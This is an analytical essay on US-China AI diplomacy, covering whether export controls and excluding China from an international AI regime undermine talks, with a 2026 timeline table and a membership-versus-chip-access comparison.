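Anthropic expects that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that it advised tougher measures instead of dialogue. Trump and Xi had agreed that same month to begin government talks on AI.

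The timing of events since then does not support the idea that pressure ends talks.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure on China | Contact between the governments |
|---|---|---|
| September | American agencies accuse six Chinese firms of distillation on the 8th, and Amodei calls for tighter controls on the 12th | First session of the AI dialogue, then an agreement on regular talks and an incident channel |
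| October | Washington bars civilian agencies from using Chinese AI | Work on the channel continues |
| November | New limits on renting advanced chips abroad | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Xi urges closer coordination on AI safety |

This counts against the claim that controls make cooperation impossible. It does not show that controls cause cooperation, because the leaders agreed to hold talks in May, before most of this pressure. The talks have produced no limit on any laboratory, and the two sides kept chip controls out of the September discussion. Pressure may harm the talks later, when they move from a channel for warnings to inspections.

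A larger lead may not keep making a deal more likely either. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is moderate. A leader that is very far ahead has less to fear from the follower, and one that is barely ahead has less to offer. Anthropic's policy might therefore persuade Beijing to negotiate but then leave Washington less interested in what Beijing could offer.

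### Exclusion without denial, and denial without exclusion

People arguing about whether exclusion provokes China often conflate leaving it out of the regime with refusing to sell it chips. Members could do either without the other.

| | China can buy advanced chips | China can't buy advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| China is a member | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, if China met its standards | The position of the Soviet Union, which joined arms-control treaties while CoCom restricted its technology imports |
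| China is not a member | A regime whose members still sold Nvidia's H200s to Chinese firms | Amodei's coordination among democracies, with tighter controls |

China already faces a form of denial, though no regime exists to exclude it. Most of the evidence of its anger and extra spending on chips since 2022 is therefore about denial rather than exclusion. Xiang and the commerce ministry object to restrictions on Chinese companies, and the ministry would do so with or without a regime. Since Beijing has already reacted to four years of controls, rules that bound only American and European laboratories would probably add little to its hostility. They might even reduce it, because they would slow the rivals China fears.

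The Global Times editorial does object to exclusion itself. Members could answer that objection by inviting China to join on the same terms as everyone else. Beijing might refuse, but it would then have a harder time presenting the rules as a plan for containment, and members would give up very little by making the offer.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute. The Cold War offers a partial answer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and limits on long-range missiles during the CoCom embargo because each gained from the other's restraint. Beijing could also gain from restraint in American laboratories, and from their safety methods, even if it received no chips.

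China might still demand chips in return for accepting inspections. If it later left the regime, members could not take back chips they had sold it. They would do better to rent it compute in their own data centres, where they could check what the chips were doing and cut off access.
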